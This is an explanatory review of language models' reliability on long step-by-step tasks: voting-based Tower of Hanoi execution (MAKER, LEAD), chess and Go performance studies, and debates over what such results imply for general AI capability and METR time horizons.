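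To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the text lowers accuracy somewhat by itself. When they put errors into the history, accuracy fell further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters showed almost none of the first effect but still showed the second, which they call self-conditioning. A model that has learned to produce the most likely continuation of a text may follow a text full of errors with more errors.

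Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show this effect. Thinking also let models do many more additions in a single answer. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80 per cent accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If its error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 additions. That would be enough for an eleven-disc tower if Hanoi moves were as easy as additions. But each position in the puzzle depends on the one before, whereas a list of numbers can be added in any order.

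A simpler task shows how a single error can persist. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B process 400 records and number each one. It made no counting mistakes in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps. When Serval raised one of the model's own numbers by ten, the model went on counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, the model returned to the right number within two steps. Irrelevant text before each record also made the count go wrong in every run. A model that miscopies a Hanoi position has a similar problem if its own last answer is its only record of where the discs are.

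The evidence is mixed on whether shortening the text a model has to read helps. Sinha and colleagues found that showing a model only its most recent turns helped. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), success fell as the number of steps grew, and it fell faster when the researchers limited the context. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that cutting the context window of Llama-3.3-70B from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 barely changed the number of steps it could reliably complete, which was about 28. These results may differ because some tasks depend on details from much earlier, which the shortened text leaves out. In a running total, the latest total contains everything a model needs from earlier steps for the next addition. The Tower of Hanoi is similar, since the current position determines the next move.

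A long text doesn't always prevent exact work, either. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-120B compute MD5, a digital fingerprint of a piece of text, through 196 calls to simple tools. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make the calls in the right order and carry four large numbers from one call to the next. Of the 34 runs that produced an answer on the better of two hosting services, 21 were exactly right. That is about one error in 400 calls, a rate that would give the model roughly even odds of solving an eight-disc tower without a mistake. Another 71 runs on the same service never produced an answer, though some of these were development runs that the researchers had stopped.

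When Pai and Xian stopped showing the model its own earlier reasoning, success collapsed. In another version, they replaced the tools with a second language model and took a majority vote on each calculation. Voting corrected most of the arithmetic errors, but the first model still sometimes miscopied the numbers it was carrying forward, which the vote didn't cover.

### One move per call

MAKER puts both the move and the record of the position to a vote. For each step, it works as follows:

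1. An ordinary program sends the model the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. The program discards the reply if it is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format. A position that doesn't contain every disc exactly once counts as wrongly formatted.
4. The program collects replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then sends the winning position to the next call.

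Each call starts afresh, so a wrong answer that loses the vote can't affect later steps.

The reliability of the vote follows from a short argument. Suppose that a single reply is right with probability p, and that all the wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case. Every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has a mirror image, with each vote reversed, in which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. The chance that the vote picks the right answer is therefore

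P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and the chance of completing s steps is P(step)^s.

With p = 0.999 and no voting, a 20-disc solution is practically impossible. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance of success to 35 per cent, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. Each extra vote of lead makes errors about a thousand times rarer, so a lead of four would be enough for 30 discs, or about a billion moves. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

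If c is the cost of one reply and v is the share of replies that pass the filter, the expected cost is roughly

cost ≈ c × s × k / (v × (2p − 1))

For 20 discs, with k = 3, p = 0.999 and nearly all replies passing, this means a little over three million replies.

Meyerson and colleagues also consider calls that each make m moves, which multiplies the cost by about 1/p^(m − 1). They stress that this multiplier grows exponentially with m, but at an error rate of one in a thousand, ten moves per call would add only about 1 per cent to the cost, while 10,000 would make it more than ten thousand times as high. The formula alone is therefore a weak argument for limiting each call to one move. A better argument is that the error rate may rise when a model has to read its own earlier work, as it did in the experiment with running totals.

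Before the full run, the researchers measured how often several models got a random step of the solution wrong. The error rates hardly changed with more discs. The reasoning model o3-mini had the lowest rate, but GPT-4.1 mini was good enough and much cheaper. The open model GPT-OSS-20B looked cheaper still, but the researchers found its hosting service less reliable. About one in a thousand of GPT-4.1 mini's normal-length replies was wrong, so the researchers chose k = 3.

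The length limit came from the same kind of measurement. Once a reply passed about 700 tokens, the error rate rose to around 10 per cent. In one such reply, the model overlooked that disc 1 was lying on disc 2. It found three legal moves when the strategy should have left exactly one, and kept repeating its reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Long replies were too rare to affect the average much, but a confusing position could produce several of them, which would violate the formula's assumption that errors on the same step are independent. If errors were independent, the first two replies would both have been wrong on one or two steps at most in the whole solution. Without strict filtering, both were wrong much more often.

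### When the votes agree on a wrong answer

The vote nearly failed at step 10,241, where MAKER needed 18 votes, far more than at any other step. The prompt listed the discs on each peg from bottom to top. One peg had disc 14 at the bottom and disc 2 on top, but in some replies the model read the list backwards, took disc 14 to be on top, and moved disc 13 onto it. The right answer won because it was still the most common.

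If a wrong answer is more common than the right one, extra votes make the right answer less likely to win. Suppose the model is right 40 per cent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The right answer then wins 23 per cent of votes that require a lead of three, and less than 2 per cent of those that require a lead of ten. One such step is enough to ruin a solution, because the next call receives only the wrong position, with nothing to indicate the error.

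Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. It hardly mattered for the Tower of Hanoi in their tests. The highest error rate they found for o4-mini on any move was 8 per cent. Even if the model had been wrong that often on every move, the formula gives a probability of about 98 per cent that a lead of five votes would solve twelve discs. The bottleneck mattered far more for Checker Jumping, which has a few hard steps.

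Their remedy, LEAD, lets a model look at several moves together when a step seems difficult. The program first asks for the next move many times, and accepts it if all the replies agree. If they don't, it asks for the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the move already made. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote on the current step, and the program accepts the first answer to lead by three votes.

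| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves | Solved by voting on single moves | Solved by LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |
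| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 60% |

With voting on single moves, GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour but nearly always solved it with 16. The difference comes from whether the solution passes through a position where the model usually chooses the wrong move, not from the number of steps.

A model can sometimes get past such a position by starting a little earlier. GPT-5.2 got the hardest step of the 15-checker puzzle right half the time when it started there, 74 per cent of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two or three moves earlier. Some history therefore helped, whereas in Sinha and colleagues' experiment a history full of errors did harm. LEAD is designed to get the benefit without the harm by keeping the sequences short and discarding those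 that disagree with the moves already made. When it did not combine sequences from different starting positions, o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers fell from 76 per cent to zero.

LEAD uses many tokens, and it can still fail if all the first replies agree on the same wrong answer. This happened so often with GPT-5.2 on 17 checkers and Qwen3 on 16 that Pushkin and Abbé changed the settings for those two cases to draw 70 replies for each step. GPT-5.2 then used about 43 million tokens per solution, compared with two million for voting on single moves.

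The errors suggest a simpler remedy. On the hardest steps that Pushkin and Abbé examined, the models mostly miswrote the board. When o4-mini had to copy a long row of red checkers, it often left one out, and GPT-5.2 often added an extra blue one. The Tower of Hanoi avoids this problem because every disc has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but leave that for future work. MAKER's filter already rejects any position with a missing or extra disc, and the same check on the number of checkers would catch these mistakes. The voting method in the table had no such filter, so the comparison doesn't show that the full MAKER system would fail on Checker Jumping. However, a filter like this can't catch a legal but wrong move, and whoever writes it has to know the puzzle's rules.

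### The plan in the prompt

MAKER's prompt contained the short alternating rule for the Tower of Hanoi, including the direction in which disc 1 cycles when the number of discs is even, so the model did not have to work out the direction. The researchers also made each move a separate step, designed the notation for the position, and wrote the program that passed the position from one step to the next and stopped after the right number of moves. For each move, the model had to determine whether disc 1 had just moved, apply the corresponding half of the rule, and write out the new position correctly.

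According to Meyerson and colleagues, language models suggest this strategy more often than any other when they aren't given one. A model could probably have supplied it, but the million-step run didn't test this. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a plain-language account from Cognizant, the company behind much of the research, describes the result as executing a known plan and names planning as the next step.

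Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that MAKER assumes people know in advance where one step ends and the next begins. They argue that in real work the boundaries are irregular and someone has to discover them. They also criticise the amount of sampling MAKER needs at every step. The objection to sampling is less serious, since the required number of votes grows so slowly, but the objection about boundaries describes a real limit. Meyerson and colleagues themselves take the steps as given and treat how best to divide a task as an open problem.

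In a small experiment on multiplication, GPT-4.1 mini itself proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the answers, and further calls to the model voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that voting can help with choosing subgoals as well as carrying out moves. But long multiplication, like the Tower of Hanoi, has a textbook method, so the model had probably seen many examples of how to split such problems.

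MAKER makes execution much less of an obstacle when every step has a clear answer that the model usually gets right. It does not show how to find the steps. For the unsolved cases of the Andrews–Curtis problem, nobody knows a strategy to write in the prompt. In Go, a model could still propose one move at a time, but a vote would only pick the move it proposes most often, which may not be a good one.

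## Language models playing Go and chess

A language model that knows the Tower of Hanoi algorithm can also explain what a ladder is in Go or why chess players castle early, but neither game has a short rule for using that knowledge to choose a move. Most of the evidence on how well general models play comes from chess, where the best had reached the level of a strong club player by November 2026. The evidence on Go is limited mainly to tests on single moves and local problems, often with older models. There appears to be no full-game Go rank for any general model released in 2026.

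### Chess ratings

A public leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, rates models by their games against chess engines and each other. On each turn the model receives the position in a standard one-line notation, a board drawn in text characters, the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning. It replies with one move. If the move is illegal it gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game. The ratings approximate those for long games on the chess site Lichess, with a program that moves at random fixed at 400. In mid-November 2026 they included:

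| Model and setting | Rating | 95% range | Games | Legal at first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (2023) | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
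| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 1430 | 1277 to 1582 | 39 | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.1, no thinking | 487 | 373 to 600 | 59 | 96.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | −83 | −171 to 5 | 208 | 83.5% |

The top rating is equivalent to roughly 2130 on the International Chess Federation (FIDE) scale. It is based on only 13 games, and the leading models' rating ranges overlap, so their order is uncertain.

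GPT-5.1 gained more than 900 points from reasoning before it moved. Written reasoning lets a model compare moves and check the opponent's replies, which is a rough form of search. It also reduced the number of illegal moves, and the ratings don't show how much of the gain came from each effect. More reasoning doesn't always help. GPT-5.5 was rated 523 at its low reasoning setting and 501 at its highest.

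GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is the oddest entry. It dates from 2023 and doesn't reason before answering, yet it rates about as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, so chess strength doesn't follow general ability very closely. Its training text probably contained a lot of chess games, which may explain the rating.

Ratings also depend heavily on the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated 2178 on this leaderboard but 1869 on another, as listed in *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2071 in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026), almost 500 points above its leaderboard rating. These tests use different opponents and scales, so only ratings from the same test are safe to compare.

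The best-known public tournament is Kaggle's Game Arena, which began in 2025. Chessdom reports that OpenAI's o3 won the arena's first chess exhibition, and that the models in the accompanying ranking played from text alone, without tools or a program to check their moves. A later Google update, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, lists Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash in the top two places. Google makes both models and owns Kaggle, but Gemini models also lead the independent leaderboard.

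A model can get through many openings by repeating moves from its training text. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 computer-generated positions that appear nowhere else, which makes such repetition harder. Each position has a single best move. In December 2025 the best model solved fewer than 40 per cent. Five human players, rated between 1700 and 2400, each tried 20 of the puzzles and solved between 40 and 75 per cent. Their sample was slightly harder than the full set.

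### Illegal moves

GPT-6 Astra's moves are legal 99.5 per cent of the time, so it tries an illegal move about once in 200 turns. If illegal moves occur independently, it has an 18 per cent chance of trying at least one in a game of 40 moves. For GPT-5.1 without thinking, whose moves are legal 96.1 per cent of the time, the chance is about 80 per cent. The random program picks only from legal moves, so it never forfeits, which helps to explain how Claude 3.7 Sonnet could be rated below it.

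Illegal moves and badly formatted answers lowered many of the earlier results. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), DeepSeek R1 won only 32.3 per cent of its games against an opponent that moved at random, and more than a third of the games were cut short. The researchers then combined R1's answers with those of two copies of GPT-4.1 mini and had GPT-4.1 produce the final answer. Every game finished, and the win rate rose to 62.9 per cent.

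Giving a model a list of legal moves prevents many illegal moves but doesn't make the model better at choosing among the legal ones. In the blitz mode of *ChessArena* (2025), such a list cut GPT-4.1's illegal moves from 18.4 to 1.6 per cent. The rate at which it found the top move did not improve, going from 59.4 per cent without the list to 53.4 per cent with it.

### The evidence on Go

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, gave models the list of moves in a Go game on the full 19×19 board and asked for the next one. An answer counted as correct if it was among the candidate moves, up to ten, that KataGo had listed for that position. Even by this lenient standard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right only 34.3 per cent of the time over 1,000 positions. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 27.3 per cent and DeepSeek R1 17.6 per cent. A network trained to imitate human beginners scored 67.4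 per cent.

All three of these language models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, uses life-and-death problems instead of full games. In each problem, the player has to find the move that saves or kills a group. The study used 200 problems at each level of difficulty, with and without four possible answers to choose from. It compared language models with KataGo and with plain Monte Carlo tree search, which had no trained network to guide it. Both search programs were limited to 200 simulations per problem.

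| Player | Easy, four options | Easy, no options | Hard, four options | Hard, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 65% | 33% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52% | 28% | 34% | 4% |
| KataGo | 97% | 49% | 58% | about 42% |
| Plain tree search | 33% | 5% | 22% | 1% |

Neither language model did much better on the hard problems than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The hard problems take about twelve moves on average to play out, compared with about three for the easy ones.

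Bai and colleagues conclude that language models lag far behind KataGo, which is true of the hard problems, but Gemini beat KataGo on the easy ones when they came without multiple-choice options. KataGo normally plays to win the whole game, so without options it may sometimes have preferred a move elsewhere on the board. The four options were all close to the problem, which would explain why KataGo did so much better with them.

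### Why knowing the theory isn't enough

A player who receives only a list of moves has to work out where the stones are and which ones have been captured. Ma and colleagues found that accuracy fell as games got longer, even in LoGos, a language model they had trained specifically on Go. When they added the current board to the input as a 19×19 grid of numbers and repeated the training, accuracy stayed high beyond move 200. Similarly, MAKER's program passes the current Tower of Hanoi position to each new call.

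A language model that is given the board position can still misread it. Every introduction to Go explains *atari*, a move that leaves an opposing group with one liberty, so that the next move can capture it. In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) tested the smaller version of LoGos after training it further on Go terms and commentary. They built 1,000 pairs of positions, with the two positions in each pair differing only in the location of one stone. The same move was atari in one position but not in the other, where the threatened group had an extra liberty.

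The model classified the move correctly in both positions for only 14.6 per cent of the pairs, while flipping a coin would get 25 per cent. It did worse because it gave both positions the same answer 84 per cent of the time, usually "atari". Its accuracy also fell as the threatened group got larger, from 69.8 per cent for two stones to 58 per cent for five or more. Counting a large group's liberties means following all its connected stones.

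KataGo estimated that this difference of one stone gave the player an average chance of winning of 48 per cent after the move if it was atari and 4.6 per cent if it wasn't. Without the threat, the opponent can take the most valuable point elsewhere. Chen and colleagues mention earlier research which found that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, tend to learn functions whose answers seldom change when a small part of the input changes. Nim is an extreme example of the opposite, a function whose answer changes all the time. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether this tendency caused the errors, and they examined only one model.

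A model can correctly label a move as atari and still prefer it to a better one. An atari is worth playing early if the opponent has to answer it, but a player can often give up two stones and take something bigger. Chen and colleagues collected 500 positions of this kind, in which the atari was a mistake. When the model labelled the move as atari and had a clear preference between it and the better move, it preferred the atari 73.1 per cent of the time. When it didn't label the move as atari, the figure was 26.3 per cent. This resembles a beginner's habit of playing every available atari, but the association doesn't prove that the label influenced the choice, and the model had a clear preference in only about 9 per cent of cases.

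Theory also leaves too many moves open. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, a 2026 study of a different kind of network, used 2,000 Go test positions in which a player had about 296 legal moves on average. The strong amateurs who had played the games chose KataGo's preferred move only 39.5 per cent of the time. Many of their other moves were presumably nearly as good, but some would have lost the game, and a principle such as "build influence in the centre" fits both kinds.

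LoGos shows that a model can choose a good move without explaining it well. Ma and colleagues had strong amateurs review 226 of its answers, and the reviewers accepted 218 of the moves. They judged 121 of the explanations for those 218 moves correct, 60 ambiguous and 37 wrong.

### Training on games, and on searches

LoGos improved so much on general models because Ma and colleagues trained it on ten million positions that KataGo had analysed. Each training text listed the player to move, several candidate moves with likely continuations, and finally the best move with a winning chance. The researchers mixed these texts with worked solutions in mathematics and programming, then used reinforcement learning with higher rewards for moves that KataGo ranked higher. The larger version of LoGos scored 88.6 per cent on their test, slightly above the 87.8 per cent of a network that imitates top amateurs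 and professionals.

Both stages were necessary. Reinforcement learning alone never brought an ordinary language model up to the beginner network's score. When the first stage taught only the best move, without the analysis, the smaller model stayed below 50 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the full method. A test that accepts up to ten moves can't by itself establish Ma and colleagues' claim that LoGos is comparable to a professional, because one misread group can decide a game. When Bai and colleagues tested LoGos on life-and-death problems, it often played elsewhere on the board, as if in the middle of a full game.

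A network can also learn chess from engine evaluations alone, without any ordinary text. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind used the engine Stockfish to evaluate the legal moves in ten million chess games, which produced 15 billion training examples. Their largest network had 270 million parameters. It estimated the value of each legal move and played the one it rated highest, without looking ahead, and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on Lichess. But Stockfish had searched to produce the evaluations, so the network learned from the results of search. It couldn't explain its moves or answer questions.

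Bhaskar and colleagues combined the two kinds of network in a model called Queen, which feeds a small language model the internal description of the board from a Leela Chess Zero network. They first trained the language model to answer questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check. They then trained it to write explanations, using examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

The next stage resembles AlphaGo Zero's training but uses text instead of numbers. For each position, Queen proposes three moves, analyses the positions that follow, and combines those analyses into one explanation of which move is best and why. Queen is then trained to produce that explanation directly. Seven rounds of this training had a large effect. The ratings below are all from the same research, but the first and last are as reported by Novaknown in *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates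 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026).

| Player | Chess rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network alone | 2987 |
| Queen after seven rounds | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Queen before the seven rounds | 1782 |
| Queen's language model without Leela's network | 514 |

A gain of 915 points on the Elo scale means that the final Queen should score about 99.5 per cent against its earlier self. Not all of this gain is due to search, because the training also used Stockfish to check Queen's candidate moves. Queen's final rating is close to 2730, the median for grandmasters in fast games on Lichess, but still 290 points below that of the network it contains. Novaknown concludes that Queen learned to put an engine's judgement into words. That seems fair, though the 514 figure does not measure what a small language model could learn about chess, because this one had trained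 with Leela's network connected throughout.

Search can also take place during the game. In 2024, John Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two ways to do this with a language model trained on board games. In one, an ordinary program built the search tree and used the model to suggest promising moves and estimate their values. In the other, the model wrote out the tree as text before choosing a move. Both methods improved the model's results at chess.

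Specialised Go programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which was far weaker without search during play, show the value of that search most clearly. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* reports that in 74 per cent of positions, KataGo's network without search chooses the same move as KataGo does after 400 simulations. Search therefore changes about one move in four, or dozens of moves over a long game, and each change may avoid a mistake.

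### Letting the model write a program

The Kaggle ranking allowed no tools, and Epoch AI gives models only a tool for submitting the answer. A model that could write and run code would not have to track the board in text, because a few dozen lines of code can store a position, apply the rules and list the legal moves without error in either game.

To choose chess moves, a model could write a program that searches several moves ahead and judges the resulting positions by counting pieces, a method that programming textbooks have described for decades. Unlike the program a model writes for the Tower of Hanoi, this would not be a complete solution, but even a simple version would exploit blunders that language models make when they choose moves in text. Eubos, one of the chess engines on the leaderboard that use search, has won 63 of its 64 games there and drawn the other.

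The same approach works badly for Go because there is no comparable way to judge a position. The plain tree search in Bai and colleagues' test followed the rules exactly, but it solved very few of the problems when it had no options to choose from. More simulations would help, but strong play has so far required a trained network. A model could write the code to train one, but the training would also need a lot of computing power. The model could also download KataGo, but the result would show that it can find and operate a Go program, which is a useful skill but different from playing Go.

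## What has been inferred about general capability

People have used both Go and the Tower of Hanoi to make forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Some concluded that AGI was closer than most experts thought after AlphaGo won at Go, a very hard game. Nine years later, language models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, an easy puzzle, and others concluded that AGI was far off. Both arguments generalize from one task to nearly all tasks, and we can use the results of 2026 to check how well that has worked.

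### Forecasts from AlphaGo

After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the risks of advanced AI, wrote in January 2016 that the win was a sign that AGI might come soon, unlike Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov. Go masters rely heavily on intuition, and a neural network had now acquired something similar. To Yudkowsky, this suggested that human intelligence is less complicated than it looks and that existing algorithms had already reached part of its foundation. He thought the next sign might be a similar jump in machines' ability to write programs.

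Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* (2016) found no genuinely new insight in AlphaGo's algorithms, only known techniques and superb engineering. If known techniques were enough for Go, they might be enough for a lot more, but the win might also be better evidence about Go than about intelligence. Critics of Yudkowsky's argument took the second view, replying that board games are where neural networks do best and that someone could have made the same argument when programs first beat people at checkers or chess.

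In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) used AlphaGo Zero as evidence in an older dispute with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", slang for a very rapid rise in the abilities of one AI system. Hanson doubted that this would happen because he expected broad ability to depend on accumulated knowledge and on many specialised components from many companies. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo Zero was stronger than its predecessor, with a simpler design and without using centuries of human Go knowledge. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play and that AlphaGo is not a general AI, but he argued that if Hanson were right, progress shouldn't look like this even in a single field.

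Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like linear regression or an algorithm for sorting lists. Such tools are superhuman at specific tasks, but most useful software combines many of them in complicated ways. He therefore learned little from the discovery of another tool about how a system as capable as the whole economy might arise.

Later events partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky was right to expect a jump in programming, but it came from language models, which start from an enormous amount of human text. The most general systems so far therefore learned from the kind of knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. Developers then added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is much closer to AlphaGo Zero's method. Hanson expected a patchwork of specialised components, but one type of network now writes prose, programs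 and mathematical proofs. In his favour, no single laboratory has pulled far ahead of the others, and even in Go, KataGo came from outside the leading AI laboratories.

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis drew a more cautious lesson from his company's success. Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality* quotes him as saying in December 2018 that board games are "quite easy in some ways" because the transition model, which gives the position that follows each possible move, is well specified. AlphaGo Zero had an exact transition model, so its search never mispredicted the effect of a move. Hassabis thought the real world would be much harder because a planner there must first work out what its actions will do. His explanation has held up better than most from that period because researchers can test it by taking the transition model away.

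### Marcus's argument from a failed puzzle

The scientist Gary Marcus responded to the Apple study within days of its release in June 2025. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957 and that first-semester students solve it routinely. He argued that if a billion-dollar system can't do the same, the chances that models like Claude or o3 will reach AGI "seem truly remote".

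The argument rests on a view Marcus has held since 1998, that neural networks generalise well to cases like those in their training data and tend to break down on others. A model that solves the puzzle with four discs can therefore appear to have a general method when it doesn't. He concluded that language models are no substitute for conventional algorithms, and that nobody should apply one to a complex problem and expect it to work reliably.

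The comparison with 1957 leaves out what each system contributed. Marcus was presumably thinking of the General Problem Solver. A person gave that program the order of subgoals, and the computer then carried out the steps without error. The language models of 2025 did not need to be given the method, but they made errors carrying it out. An old program can outperform a newer system on one task without being closer to general intelligence, as a pocket calculator can outperform a child at arithmetic.

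Marcus acknowledged an objection already circulating online, that many people also get the puzzle wrong with eight discs. He answered that people often fail for lack of memory, which shouldn't be a problem for a machine with gigabytes of it. He also argued that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer, so a system that makes human-like mistakes in arithmetic wouldn't qualify. The point about memory is fairly weak, since a language model can't use those gigabytes as a notepad unless it writes and runs a program. Reliability is reasonable to want, but requiring it makes the definition of AGI stricter than "as capable as a person".

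### Why a toy failure need not carry over

LawrenceC posted a long reply, *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), on the forum LessWrong the same month. Its main argument is that even if the Apple result holds and language models can never write out thousands of moves without an error, this wouldn't show that they are unable to reason, because reasoning isn't something a system either has or lacks.

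Any agent with limited computing power has to rely on rules of thumb. People catch balls without solving differential equations, and most mathematicians work from intuition much of the time. The useful question is how far such rules carry over to work that matters, and testing whether a model can execute an algorithm by hand doesn't answer it. LawrenceC admits to almost certainly being unable to write out the 1,023 moves for ten discs without a mistake, and would instead write a script, which the models can also do. Because ordinary chat products already let models run code, LawrenceC sees no reason to judge them without it.

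Marcus had written that a bright and patient seven-year-old can solve the puzzle. One reader of the LessWrong post objected that the child can handle the toy and try things out, whereas the models had to write an error-free procedure in a fixed format, which few children could do.

The post places the Apple study in a 60-year series of claims that neural networks have fundamental limits. Typically, someone picks a toy problem, shows that current networks fail at it, and infers a limit on networks in general. LawrenceC asks for three things before accepting such a claim:

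- The evidence should be a strong empirical trend or a theorem that applies to the real systems.
- The claim should cover the abilities that make people optimistic, such as writing software, or explain why the limit will matter there.
- It should give a reason why the limit will survive further progress and researchers' efforts to remove it.

This is a good case against the inference, but it doesn't show why the models failed. People may fail at eight discs because they get bored or lose their place, while models may fail for quite different reasons. LawrenceC also reports some evidence for Marcus's side. Claude did much better on River Crossing with three pairs when the prompt used the puzzle's common names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", instead of actors and agents. Its final answer was sometimes right even though its written reasoning had failed. Changing the names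 doesn't change the puzzle, so Claude was probably remembering a solution.

Marcus also wrote that systems which can't manage an eight-disc tower would not "solve physics". No system has done so, but mathematics gives a fair test of the forecast. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later settled the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. These models descend from the ones that failed the Apple test, so failure at Hanoi was a very poor guide to what the same approach would achieve in mathematics a year later. These results don't meet Marcus's demand for reliability, because a model that can prove a theorem can still get a simple list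 wrong.

### Exact execution

The arguments over both tasks have raised five possible obstacles to reaching general ability with current methods: executing steps exactly, completing long tasks, planning hierarchically, learning in unfamiliar settings, and pursuing goals without a checkable answer.

The Apple study made exact execution famous as a barrier. A small model has since made more than a million correct Hanoi moves in a row, with voting and an outside program to keep track of the discs. The recent evidence is weaker for a single model writing a single answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay from July 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that Apple's results came from a training quirk in obsolete models and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. That is plausible, but Bubeck works for the company that makes the newer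 models and gives no success rates by number of discs.

The mathematical results are better documented, though they test something slightly different. Every step of a finished proof has to be right, as in a Hanoi solution, but a mathematician can try an approach, find the gap and start again before presenting the final version. In the Apple test, a single illegal move in the answer made the whole answer fail. A proof therefore shows that a model can find and repair its errors, which matters more for most work than never making one, but it doesn't show that the model's error rate per step is low.

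Low error rates still matter when nobody checks the steps. Tal Linzen, whose lab at New York University found results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that he wants AI systems to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning.

### Long tasks

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take human experts. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of five hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours. The model itself may take more or less time.

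*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reconsiders a forecast of this measure made in January, when the longest horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra had predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous leader, and she considered her forecast much too low. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

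In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Cotra, the time horizon doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a doubling every four months. At the slower rate, the horizon grows slightly less than fourfold in a year, compared with eightfold at the faster rate.

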